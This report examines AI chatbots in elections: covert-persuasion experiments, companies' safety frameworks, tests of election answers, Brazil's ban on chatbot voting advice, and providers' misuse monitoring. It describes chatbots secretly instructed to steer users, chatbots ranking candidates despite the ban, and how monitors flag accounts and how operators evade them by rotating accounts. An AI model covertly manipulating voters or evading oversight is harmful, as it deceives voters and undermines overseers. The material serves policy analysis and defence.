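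For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end one of those two groups had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Velez and colleagues found that eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. They then treated support for a $1,500 monthly payment as a vote. Covert persuasion gained about 1 percentage point, which was within the margin of error, and the open conversation gained 21 points.

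The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added news stories and conversation starters about the economy to create openings. When it did raise the subject, it typically used 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The rarity of mentions only partly explains the result, because users with more openings for the subject were no more persuaded.

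People do not often bring up elections with AI models on their own. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation.

Some features of the experiment probably made persuasion easier than it would be in an election. Few Americans have firm views on basic income, and the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. But persuasion was also harder because the instructions were deliberately restrained and the researchers did not train the model to be persuasive.

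The experiment also tests only one threat, a company that secretly steers its own users. Such a company risks losing customers, since participants with the covert chatbot rated it as more biased and were less willing to recommend it. An operator with a fake persona has no customers to lose and can start the political conversation directly, as the people who cloned an Iranian activist's account did. For that threat, the open conversation may be the better guide, provided that the target replies.

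### Small effects in close races

Even a small effect can decide a close election. Vargiu and Nai note that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, and campaigns still consider it worth paying for.

Suppose a campaign's chatbot has real conversations with 2% of the voters in a state of 5 million voters, or 100,000 people. If it gains its candidate 2 percentage points among them, roughly what the Harris chatbot achieved, that would add 2,000 votes. If only a third of the effect lasts until election day a month later, about 670 votes are left, and a rival with an equally good chatbot could cancel those out. But 670 votes is more than the 537-vote margin that decided Florida, and with it the US presidency, in 2000.

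Covert steering by a popular chatbot would have a smaller effect on each person but could reach many more people. If 30% of the same voters used one chatbot and it gained 1 percentage point among them, the total would be 15,000 votes. The 1 point is a generous assumption because it comes from an easy issue, and the true effect may be zero. Still, a total of that size is why an average effect that looks negligible in a journal article could worry an election authority.

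The danger is probably greatest in contests that voters know little about, such as ballot measures, primaries and local races. These have more undecided voters and less advertising for a model to compete with, and a few hundred votes may decide them. A persuasion test based on a presidential race would therefore understate the risk in these contests. Because the effect fades, conversations in the last few days before the vote have the most influence.

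### How companies' safety frameworks treat persuasion

OpenAI used to track persuasion as one of four main risks, along with cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for deciding whether a model is safe to release, rated each on a scale from "low" to "critical". By April 2025 recent models had already reached "medium" for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

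That month OpenAI dropped persuasion as a tracked category. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning, and its investigations of misuse. A tracked risk now had to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new, and instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI did not say in the announcement which criteria persuasion failed to meet.

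Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader societal and regulatory issue (Fortune, 2025). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI had not even made persuasion a "research category", its label for risks it was still studying.

There is a case for OpenAI's decision, because persuasion by conversation is slower than a cyberattack and its effects fade. But Hackenburg and colleagues showed that those effects can be measured, and an election result is hard to undo. The measures that replaced the category, a ban on campaign use and investigations of fake accounts, also would not reveal that a routine update had made the model 3.5 points more persuasive.

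OpenAI has since returned to harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to show how it meets new laws. The document covers manipulation alongside the other three risks named in the EU's Code of Practice. However, the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of OpenAI's approach, and the company is rewriting it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) links the rewrite to a model that came close to a critical threshold for cyber capabilities.

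Google moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when Google DeepMind (2025), its AI laboratory, added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts and severe harm could reasonably result. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still labels the level "exploratory" and gives no number for "substantially". Google does not recommend the most expensive protection against theft for such a model, arguing that the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. That argument is weaker in the last days of a campaign, when there is little time to respond.

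Google DeepMind (2026) describes experiments in which researchers record participants' attitudes, randomly assign the participants to a model that tries to steer them or to a baseline without AI, and then measure both attitudes and behaviour. The company separately measures how well manipulation works and how readily the model attempts it.

Anthropic's second manipulation tier also depends partly on whether a model can change beliefs, but its campaign simulation has no human participants, so it can't measure this in people.

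### What a persuasion tier could be

Under the Code, a signatory must define risk tiers for harmful manipulation by what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and they must include at least one that the model has not yet reached. For some other risks, a company may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable, but the Code allows no such exception for the four named risks. "Substantially change beliefs" is hard to call measurable without a number attached.

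| Possible tier | Has any model reached it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| More persuasive than expert humans in a text conversation | Yes | Does not indicate how many votes would change |
| An average effect of 10 points on a fixed set of issues | Yes, GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 GPT-4o | Depends heavily on the issues |
| An average effect of 20 points on the same issues | Not in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, where the highest estimate was 15.9 | People may have a limit to how far they will move, so no model might ever reach it |
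| A gain of 2 percentage points in stated votes among people who can ignore the chatbot | Unknown | Expensive and slow to test |

The last tier comes closest to the harm that the safeguards are meant to prevent. It also fits the Code's requirement of external validity, meaning that test results should be a reasonable guide to what happens outside the test. But the experiment by Velez and colleagues was too small to show whether a model had reached this tier. Their estimate was 1 percentage point, with a 95% range from −1.6 to 3.7, so a true effect of 2 points remains possible. A company using the same design would need roughly 9,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point effect.

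No company could run such a trial for every update. A workable rule would use the cheap laboratory experiment to decide when a field trial is needed, and treat the field trial as decisive. After each major round of training, the provider would repeat the laboratory test on the same set of issues, which would include low-profile ballot measures as well as national questions. If the effect rose by, say, 3 points over the last version that had gone through a field trial, the provider would have to run a new field trial. The change in GPT-4o would have triggered one under this rule.

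As in red teaming, the laboratory test should cover both the public version of the model and a version without safeguards. The version without safeguards should use the strongest known persuasion methods, including having a second model select its replies.

The provider should report the share of inaccurate claims next to each effect. Campaigns are supposed to change minds with accurate facts, and a tier based on persuasion alone would count a model that argues well and truthfully as dangerous. If one chatbot gains 10 points with 5% of its claims wrong and another gains 10 points with 30% wrong, a regulator who sees only the point gains cannot tell them apart.

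## Testing the answers that voters receive

A chatbot can affect an election without persuading anyone. When a voter asks whether a polling place has closed, a correct answer matters more than a balanced one. If the chatbot says that polls close at eight when they close at seven, the voter may arrive too late.

Answers to voters go wrong in four main ways. A chatbot may get a date or rule wrong, make something up about a candidate, summarise a dispute in one side's favour, or recommend whom to vote for. Paragraph 39(e) of the EU's election guidelines recommends metrics for the accuracy of election answers but does not define any, and no single metric could cover all four failures.

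### Checking facts

The tester needs an answer key for dates and rules, ideally one that election officials have written or approved. Each entry should include the correct answer, the area where it applies, and the date someone last checked it.

The campaign group Eko ran a similar test in Brazil, described in *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo* (Lopes, 2026). Between 24 June and 1 July, its researchers put the same 25 questions to four chatbots and compared the answers with electoral law, court decisions, official information and news reports. They found that 24% of Meta AI's answers were partly or wholly wrong, compared with 12% for ChatGPT and Grok and 8% for Gemini. Some of the errors concerned electoral deadlines.

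With 25 questions, the gap between Gemini and ChatGPT is one question. An error rate also counts all mistakes equally. Suppose two chatbots each make ten mistakes in 200 answers. One mostly gets deadlines and polling places wrong, and the other mostly gets candidates' earlier careers wrong. Both score 95%, but the first is far more likely to stop someone from voting, so testers should report that kind of error separately. They should also distinguish wrong answers from refusals, and bare refusals from those that send the voter to the right election office.

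Testers need to ask each question more than once. OpenAI's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026), a compliance plan that the company filed with Brazil's electoral court, acknowledges that the same prompt can produce different answers. If a chatbot gets a question wrong one time in ten, a tester has to ask it 29 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the error. The tester should start a new conversation each time and vary the wording, since voters will not use the tester's phrasing.

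Invented facts about candidates are harder to test for, because nobody can write an answer key that lists everything a candidate has not done. Testers have to check each claim in an answer instead. ITS Rio's *Boca de IA* (2026), a series of tests by a technology research institute in Rio de Janeiro, counted answers with a wrong party, a wrong date or a made-up candidacy. In May, 4% of answers had such an error. Some were only out of date, as when DeepSeek placed the presidential hopeful Ronaldo Caiado in a party he had left.

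Some bad answers would pass a fact check. In one answer that ITS Rio reproduced, Claude gave the correct month for Brazil's election, October 2026, but told the user that this was not "this year" and then added that it was currently 2026.

Questions about pictures need a separate test. *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026), an AFP report published by The Star, describes a fake photograph of the presidential candidate Flávio Bolsonaro with a businessman under investigation for banking fraud. In March, Grok said the photograph was real and gave a date for the meeting.

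### Checking for slant

No official can supply the correct summary of an argument between two parties, so testers write pairs of prompts that differ only in their political side. A tester might request the best case for the governor's school plan in one prompt and the best case for the challenger's in the other. If the first gets six paragraphs and the second gets two sentences and a warning, the model is treating the sides differently, and the tester can show this without deciding what a perfect answer would be.

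Anthropic tests Claude for even-handedness before each model launch, measuring how consistently, thoughtfully and impartially it responds to prompts that express views from across the political spectrum. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. Anthropic has published the method and the prompts, so outsiders can repeat the test on Claude or competing models.

A high score for even-handedness does not mean that the answers are true. Two equally long and courteous essays could get full marks even if one had three times as many errors. The score alone also does not show which side the failures in the remaining 5% favour. They amount to bias if they all favour one party, but are only a nuisance if they are split evenly.

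Comparing candidates in pairs works better in a two-sided contest than in a crowded one. In one answer that ITS Rio reproduced, ChatGPT named eleven presidential hopefuls, which would make 55 pairs. A tester could instead compare how the model treats each candidate with how it treats the candidates on average.

OpenAI's political bias evaluation uses about 500 prompts, some ordinary and others emotionally charged, with five versions for each of 100 topics. According to OpenAI, a language model grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, expressing political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side when several are relevant, and refusing without good reason. The company reported that bias scores for its GPT-5 models were about 30% lower than for earlier ones, and that less than 0.01% of sampled ChatGPT responses from real use showed signs of political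 bias.

The last figure understates the rate among political answers if the sample included conversations about other subjects. If one response in 200 concerned politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 2% of the political ones. To reassure voters, a company should report the rate among political answers, preferably those about candidates in the weeks before a vote.

Tests can also go wrong by rewarding balance. Questions such as whether a country's voting machines are rigged belong in the test of facts, because an answer that gives equal space to evidence and rumour may sound fair while misleading the voter. Mori (2026), in *Plataformas de IA generativa têm reforçado desconfiança no sistema eleitoral, diz estudo*, reported that InternetLab, a Brazilian research centre, had found that generative AI tools were reinforcing distrust of the electoral system. The Brazilian Report's *Chatbots refuse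 to pick a candidate for Brazilian voters, then pick one* (2026) described chatbots that mostly got election facts right but still cast doubt on the voting machines.

### Search and live data

A model's training data ends months before its release, so it has no information about a polling place that moved last week unless it looks it up. To test whether Claude does this, Anthropic wrote more than 200 prompts about the US midterms, covering candidates, voting procedures, dates and key races, and tried three variations of each. Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92% of the prompts and Sonnet 4.6 for 95%. Anthropic concluded that people asking about the midterms are "consistently routed to up-to-date information".

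This conclusion goes beyond what the test measured. With a search rate of 92%, Opus 4.7 answered about 50 of the 600 prompts from memory. When it did search, it still had to find a reliable page and report it correctly. Suppose it searches 92% of the time, finds a current and reliable page in 90% of those searches, and reports that page correctly 95% of the time. Searching would then produce correct answers to only 79% of the prompts, though the model might answer some of the others correctly from memory. A better test would ask the same questions and score the final answers against an answer key.

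In ITS Rio's tests in Brazil, the share of answers in which it found official sources rose from 12% to 30% between March and May, and the share with news or polling sources rose from 55% to 75%. But the rate of invented or outdated facts stayed at 4%. Perplexity cited Polymarket, a foreign betting market, as a source on the presidential race. ChatGPT cited what appears to be an accountancy firm on when candidacies become official.

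Live data from a trusted supplier avoids some of these problems. In the United States, ChatGPT now takes information on registration, deadlines and voting locations from Democracy Works, a nonpartisan organisation that compiles it with state and local officials and tracks changes. Claude displays a banner that sends people with such questions to TurboVote, which Democracy Works also runs. Because both companies depend on the same supplier, an error in its data could reach users of both chatbots. The banner also does not correct any wrong answer that Claude gives beneath it.

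On 20 October, two weeks before the midterms, OpenAI announced that its Democracy Works connection was live in the US. If the connection had only just started, it came too late for people in the many states where registration had already closed. The company also arranged for live vote counts from the Associated Press, a news agency, in the US and Brazil. These can stop a chatbot from announcing the wrong winner on election night, but they start only after the polls close, so they cannot help anyone vote. Neither source is a test of whether ChatGPT describes the candidates fairly.

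Outside tests around the midterms showed that a model can do well on one measure but not on another. In the Brennan Center's tests, Claude resisted false claims about fraud but made a mistake about how officials count ballots. That mistake would not affect a score for even-handedness, but a tester with an answer key would catch it.

### Voting advice in the Netherlands

Dutch voters have long used online questionnaires that compare their opinions with the parties' positions, so many of them see nothing wrong with getting advice from a computer. Theo Araujo, a communication researcher in Amsterdam, told AFP that one in ten people in a study during the 2025 Dutch elections were likely to use chatbots to look for information about candidates.

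In October 2025, shortly before the parliamentary election, the Dutch data protection authority published a study of how well chatbots give voting advice. The authority gave four chatbots the views of invented voters and compared their recommendations with those of two established questionnaires. It had designed each voter's views to match a particular party, so there was a right answer for each voter.

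In 56% of cases, the chatbots put either the right-wing Party for Freedom or the left-wing GreenLeft-Labour alliance first. For one chatbot, the figure was over 80%. Some other parties almost never came first, even when the voter's views matched theirs.

This design avoids having to define neutral advice. If a voter holds all the positions of a small Christian party and the chatbot recommends the Party for Freedom, the recommendation is wrong, whatever the cause. The larger parties' names may just appear more often in the model's training data. The same method could work for any election in which the parties publish their positions on a common list of questions.

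### Brazil bans recommendations

Brazil went further and banned chatbots from giving any voting advice. Its Superior Electoral Court (TSE) both organises elections and settles disputes about them. On 2 March 2026, seven months before the general election, the court approved new rules on AI (Richter, 2026, *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections*). One rule banned people, from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, from posting new AI-made or AI-altered content that uses the image or voice of a candidate or other public figure. The ban applied even to correctly labelled content (TSE, 2026).

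The chatbot rule in Resolution 23.755 forbids providers of AI systems to "rank, recommend, suggest or prioritise" candidates, campaigns or parties, even if the user requests it. It also forbids them to express opinions, recommend a vote, or favour or disfavour anyone politically, directly or indirectly.

Supporters of such a ban worry that voters will mistake a chatbot's judgement for an objective one. Araujo told AFP that people were likely to assume chatbots were neutral and therefore read their answers less critically. Flávio Bolsonaro encouraged this belief by urging followers on X to "ask Chat what the truth is". But comparing candidates is useful, and a voter who cares most about hospitals and cannot read a dozen manifestos may reasonably ask which candidate has promised what. Because the rule also covers indirect favouring, a cautious provider might refuse to answer.

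Lawyers also doubted that the court could enforce the rule. In Courthouse News' *Brazil court bans AI chatbots from offering election advice*, electoral lawyer Fernando Neisser pointed out that a court resolution cannot create a new penalty. Neisser added that the court had worked with social media companies since 2018 but had no such relationship with OpenAI. João Victor Archegas, a researcher at ITS Rio, thought companies would find it difficult to build a separate version of a model just for the election period.

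#### What the tests found

ITS Rio ran its first round of tests in March, before the rule took effect. The researchers opened a new free account with each of seven chatbots and asked questions in Portuguese that ordinary voters might ask, such as whom to vote for and who would be the best president for the economy. They also asked about candidates for governor in five states. On average, 66% of each chatbot's answers ranked candidates in some way.

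AFP ran its own test in April, weeks after the court set the new rules. When asked for the best candidates, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini all produced rankings. ChatGPT called Tarcísio de Freitas and Romeu Zema the "technically" best options, although Tarcísio had ruled out running. President Lula came between second and fifth on the chatbots' lists, while Flávio Bolsonaro, his main rival, came last or did not appear. OpenAI said it trains ChatGPT not to favour candidates. Google said that Gemini's answers depend on users' prompts and do not necessarily reflect the company's views, but the court's rule applies even when a user requests a ranking.

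Another April test, published around the start of July, reached a similar result. The Observatório IA nas Eleições, a project of two Brazilian civil society groups, gave five chatbots the same 14 prompts. According to Bahia Notícias' *Chatbots de IA ignoram normas do TSE e tentam influenciar eleitores* (2026), ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek readily ranked candidates by their own criteria. Meta AI sometimes avoided ranking them but changed the order of names between answers. Carla Rodrigues, who coordinates the project, called the problem "false neutrality" because the rankings look like technical analysis but rest on vague criteria.

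ITS Rio repeated its test in May, about two months after the rule took effect. The average had risen to 78%.

| Chatbot | Answers with a ranking, March | Answers with a ranking, May |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% |

Most of the rise came from Meta AI, which had blocked election questions in March, so the rise does not mean that the rule backfired. Meta replaced the underlying model in early April, and by May every Meta AI answer that ITS Rio analysed contained a list, table or hierarchy of candidates. The May percentages are consistent with eleven scored answers per chatbot. Each answer would then account for about nine percentage points, and Claude's apparent increase would come from about four answers. ITS Rio could have measured the changes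 more reliably by asking each question ten times.

Meta AI's 0% in March shows that a provider can choose to treat election questions differently from others, although blocking them all is much easier than answering them while following the rule.

Eko's study, published in August, also tested whether the user's politics affected the answers. The researchers invented a right-wing, a progressive and a neutral voter. They told the chatbots the political positions of the first two, and asked every question as each of the three. The chatbots recommended candidates and in some cases changed their answers to suit the profile. A test from a blank account would miss these changes, even though many real users have told their chatbot a good deal about themselves.

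In the same month, Terra's *Quem é o melhor candidato?* (2026) reported the results of ITS Rio's fourth round, which covered the presidential race and governor's races nationwide. The chatbots ranked politicians in 90% of cases. The two averages are not directly comparable because this round included many more races than the one in May.

On 23 September, Panho (2026) reported on a much larger survey in *Ferramentas de IA sugerem candidatos e podem influenciar decisão do eleitor*. Six AI tools gave 18,360 answers in 1,679 conversations, or about eleven per conversation, and again the tools suggested candidates. Conversation length matters because a chatbot that at first declines to choose a candidate may choose one after a few more questions. The Brazilian Report described this pattern later that week, and red teamers had also found more failures in long conversations than in single prompts.

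Two days before the first round of voting on 4 October, a study by the Getulio Vargas Foundation (FGV), a Brazilian university and research institution, seemed to suggest the opposite. Caparroz (2026), in *IAs evitam indicar voto, mas Lula aparece antes de Flávio Bolsonaro*, reported that the systems avoided recommending a vote but named Lula before Flávio Bolsonaro in 98.7% of the answers that mentioned both.

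The chatbots may have improved between August and October, but the two results don't establish this. ITS Rio counted rankings and the FGV result concerned recommendations, so both results could be correct about the same answers.

#### What the court did

Journalists, campaigners and researchers ran the published tests. The accounts of these tests mention no test by the court itself and no penalty for any provider. According to The Brazilian Report, the court saw little reason to worry.

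In an ordinance of 27 July, Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE, 2026) ordered providers with more than five million monthly users in the country to file compliance plans by 16 August. Chatbot providers had to describe their technical safeguards against recommending or favouring candidates, and to state whether and how often they ran stress tests before and during the election period. Under the ordinance, a company's own statements are not sufficient proof, and the court may carry out a technical audit.

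A company that filed no plan would be publicly named, come under direct supervision and lose access to registrations related to paid political promotion. Losing that access would have little effect on OpenAI, which bans political advertising. For other breaches, the ordinance refers to ordinary legal action. Diogo Rais, an electoral lawyer, told AFP that the court could order a daily fine, though nobody had set the amount in advance and a company could challenge it.

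OpenAI and X both filed plans, and X's plan (2026) covered Grok as well as the social network. In the public version of OpenAI's plan, the monitoring and evidence column is blacked out for the measures on political neutrality. OpenAI cites its political bias evaluation as part of its answer on stress tests. That evaluation checks for five faults, which include refusing political questions without good reason but not ranking candidates. A model could therefore do well on it while breaking the Brazilian rule in every conversation about the presidency.

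The plan also excludes material from outside apps that users can open inside ChatGPT, including candidate rankings and voting recommendations. OpenAI argues that it neither writes nor controls this content. A voter who reads such a ranking in a ChatGPT window may not realize that it came from an outside app.

The ordinance keeps detailed stress-test results confidential, which is reasonable if publishing them would teach people how to get round the safeguards. But that reason carries little weight for a plain question such as "Who is the best candidate?", which anyone can type. The companies' final reports are due on 19 December, eight weeks after the second round, and do not have to include the stress-test results.

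Brazil's electoral court is unusually fast, and Neisser said it could get content removed within an hour or two. That speed helps with public posts, but a chatbot's answer is private and the next user may get a different one, so there is nothing to take down. The court would have to order a change to the system and then test whether it worked.

#### What counts as a recommendation

Anyone with an account can check whether a chatbot obeys Brazil's rule, without access to the model or the company's records, which is an advantage over rules about internal procedures. But two testers can read the same answer and disagree about whether it breaks the rule. With no case law to follow, ITS Rio treated every ranking as forbidden, whatever the criterion. A narrower reading would cover only answers that steer the voter towards someone.

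| Answer to "Who is the best candidate for president?" | If every ranking counts | If only steering counts |
|---|---|---|
| Names two politicians as the "technically" best options | Violation | Violation |
| Picks the candidate closest to the views the user has described | Violation | Violation |
| Declines to choose, then lists candidates by their standing in the polls | Violation | Probably allowed |
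| Declines to choose, then lists all candidates alphabetically with their main proposals | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| Refuses to discuss the election | Allowed | Allowed |

The third row matters most because many real answers resemble it. In May, Claude told ITS Rio's researchers that it could not recommend anyone. It then described who was leading in recent polls, which newspapers do every week. If the court considers this a violation, most chatbots were breaking the rule for months. Otherwise, the 78% and 90% figures overstate the problem by an unknown amount.

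Nascimento (2026), in *Cinco testes para chatbots eleitorais em 2026*, argued in August that Brazil had a rule but lacked public tests to check whether chatbots obeyed it. The court could have supplied much of what was missing with a protocol of a few pages. Such a protocol would list sample questions and give examples of allowed and forbidden answers, including how to handle polls. It would set the number of repetitions, the length of the conversations and what the chatbot may know about the user. It would also include questions that chatbots must still answer, such as what each candidate proposes on crime, so that a chatbot that blocked everything would not get a full score. Some of the test wording should stay secret, as in red teaming.

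#### Why Lula came first

The chatbots' ordering was systematic, since a random order would have put Lula first about half the time rather than 98.7% of the time, but we can't tell why from the figure. Even the report on the study said that the figure was no sign of political preference, though it looks like strong evidence of bias.

Lula was the sitting president and led in at least some polls. In one that Terra reported in August, he had 39% in the first round and Flávio Bolsonaro had 30%. Lula's party also has a lower number on Brazil's voting machines than Bolsonaro's, 13 against 22. A chatbot that always started with the incumbent, the poll leader or the lowest number would put Lula first without preferring his policies, while one that used alphabetical order would put Bolsonaro first.

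The May answers that ITS Rio reproduced suggest that the order in which a chatbot names candidates can follow the source it cites. Claude cited a poll that Lula led and named Lula first, while Perplexity cited betting odds that favoured Flávio Bolsonaro and put him first.

A tester can separate these explanations by using races where they predict different orders. In Brazil, right-wing candidates lead some races for governor and left-wing candidates lead others. If a chatbot names the poll leader first in both kinds of race, it is probably following the polls. If it names the left-wing candidate first even where that candidate is far behind, bias is a much better explanation. The tester should also compare how many words the chatbot gives each candidate, how favourable those words are, and whether it mentions scandals for only one of them.

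Omissions also matter, but the 98.7% figure does not count them because it covers only answers that named both men. In AFP's April test, some lists left out Flávio Bolsonaro. ITS Rio found that few chatbots mentioned the candidates with the lowest poll ratings.

Being named first may still help a candidate, whatever the reason for the order. A provider could remove the advantage by putting names in random order whenever the user has not asked about polls. Outsiders could check this easily. In 1,000 answers that name two candidates, each should come first between about 470 and 530 times.

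## How providers monitor use after release

Red teams test a model with requests they invent, but after release a provider can see what people actually ask for, including misuse that no tester thought of. The provider keeps records of conversations, runs classifiers over them, links accounts that seem to belong together, and has people investigate the most suspicious ones. It then bans accounts, passes identifying details to other companies, and writes new detection rules from what it learned. Anthropic lists much the same steps for its own investigations.

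A provider can notice an influence operation earlier than a social network, which usually notices one only after the posts are circulating. Anthropic often sees operators while they are still choosing targets and writing material. Once the operation launches, the company can no longer observe it directly and has to rely on public sources.

### What the provider keeps

A classifier can check each message as it arrives, but a provider can link messages sent days apart only if it has kept the earlier ones.

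These records are sensitive because they can reveal users' political opinions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts such opinions in a special category of data, which companies may process only under certain exceptions, such as explicit consent. A provider that monitors for election misuse searches for political conversations, and these can include people asking a chatbot to help them choose between two parties and telling it things they may not tell a colleague. The GDPR allows monitoring, but the provider needs a legal basis for it and should keep only the data it needs for that purpose, and only for as long as it needs it.

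In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible business customers that it deletes their prompts and answers after processing them. Its existing safety checks for these customers assess each interaction separately.

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, as an exception to its zero-retention terms, because some misuse can be detected only across many requests. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, its staff cannot read these conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them for reasons such as an automated flag, and each access goes into a log they can't alter.

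The new rule does little for elections so far. It covers only the Mythos class of models, while the influence operations in Anthropic's September report used the older Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The thirty-day retention period is also short for a political campaign. If an operator profiles voters in August and writes to them in late October, the August records are gone by then unless they were flagged.

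OpenAI and Anthropic are both working on a compromise. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted their policies in August, when OpenAI announced its Private Safety Processing system. The system keeps conversations in storage the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage under the customer's encryption keys. Software looks for patterns across the conversations and sends OpenAI only the type and severity of a suspected problem. Anthropic is introducing a similar option that keeps the monitoring data in the customer's cloud.

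This protects a hospital or a law firm well. It works less well when the customer is the operator, for example if an advertising agency ran fake news sites on the side. OpenAI could cut the agency off after an alert, but its staff couldn't read the articles to find out who was behind them or to warn other companies what to look for.

### A hundred conversations in ten million

Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models, each prompted or specially trained to detect one type of violation. Several can run at once while a conversation continues, according to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026).

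When malicious use is rare, even a very accurate classifier can flag far more harmless conversations than malicious ones. Suppose 100 out of 10 million conversations about an election are malicious. A classifier that catches 99% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would flag 99 malicious conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones.

| Conversations | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
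|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Legitimate | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

Fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. If the provider automatically blocked every flagged conversation, it would wrongly block about 10,000 legitimate political ones. Many of these would probably come from speechwriters, satirists and researchers, since their requests look most like misuse. If staff read every flagged conversation instead, they would read the same 10,000 to find 99 malicious ones, which would strain staffing and intrude on users' privacy.

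Catching every malicious conversation would hardly change the share of flags that are correct. Reducing false alarms helps more, but for half the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one legitimate conversation in 100,000, a hundred times fewer than in the example.

The 0.1% in the example is realistic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a system aimed mainly at requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of real use. At that rate, the example would still produce about 5,000 false flags, and only 2% of all flags would be correct. Misuse is probably harder to detect in elections, because deceptive campaign messages resemble honest ones more closely than nerve agent recipes resemble ordinary chemistry questions.

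The same system uses two stages. A check that needs little computing power screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate check. Suppose the second check in the election example keeps 95% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones. The provider would be left with 94 malicious conversations and 100 legitimate ones, which people could read in a few days. But this assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, and if the first wrongly flags a satirical speech, the second may well do the same.

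### Why accounts reveal more than messages

Counting flags by account helps much more. Suppose the 100 malicious conversations come from five accounts with 20 conversations each, the legitimate ones come from 500,000 accounts of the same size, and the provider investigates only accounts with at least three flags. All five malicious accounts qualify. A legitimate account has about a one in 900,000 chance of getting three false flags in 20 conversations, so the provider would expect fewer than one to qualify. Its investigators would examine five or six accounts instead of 10,000 conversations.

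In practice, false flags cluster on certain people. If 1,000 of the legitimate accounts belong to speechwriters, and the classifier wrongly flags a tenth of their conversations, about 320 of those accounts will reach three flags. So someone still has to review the accounts before banning them.

Summaries can save the time it takes to read a whole account. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic monitored an early version of Claude that could operate a computer. One model summarised each interaction in a few hundred tokens (short pieces of text). A model then combined hundreds of those summaries, usually from one user, into a report that cited the original conversations so that a person could check it.

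A single click on a website could be part of a software test or part of a fraud that sells fake clicks, and only the pattern of activity shows which. A single rewritten news story is ambiguous in the same way. Reviewers judged 96% of the monitoring system's individual summaries accurate enough to decide whether there was harm. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its instructions had not specifically mentioned them.

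Operators can evade a per-account count by opening more accounts. With one malicious conversation on each of 100 accounts, no account in the example would reach three flags. The provider then has to link accounts by what they share, such as an internet address, a daily schedule, or instructions pasted in word for word. In several cases, Anthropic found documents of political doctrine that operators had reused almost unchanged across hundreds of sessions.

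In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor on hacking tasks split among many accounts. The monitor grouped similar requests from all users. When a group contained enough mildly suspicious requests, a language model read them together. In simulated traffic, the monitor caught the attacks about 30% earlier than one that judged each conversation alone, but its advantage narrowed as ordinary traffic grew.

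Grouping similar requests is particularly risky in politics, because real people who agree with each other also write similar things. If a party gives 5,000 volunteers the same template for a letter to the editor, a chatbot may receive 5,000 nearly identical requests. Similar text is therefore only a reason to look closer. Investigators need evidence of concealment, such as one person posing as 50 citizens.

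### What gave three operations away

The French agency LKM Company was behind about 70 fake news sites. Its requests to Claude were unusually uniform. Each specified the same data format, exact character limits, and three or four links to other articles on the same site. The account also had Claude rewrite the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences, which is hard to explain as one person expressing their own politics.

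The strongest evidence was on the open web, though no single article would have revealed it. LKM had registered the sites' addresses from France within ten weeks in mid-2025 and ran them all on shared hosting behind a single deployment. Investigators could therefore connect about 70 apparently independent newsrooms to one Claude account. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. More than 250 fake accounts on X, most of them created in June and July, commented on the network's stories.

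One person in the rural district of Gaibandha, Bangladesh, rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid usage limits and detection. The operator supported the Awami League, which had been out of power since the July 2024 uprising, though Anthropic found no proof that the party was involved. A program called "fake_news_3.py" requested Bengali material in fixed batches of 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image-generator prompts. The material was for livestreams on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, and the operator wanted it simple enough for "even village people" to understand.

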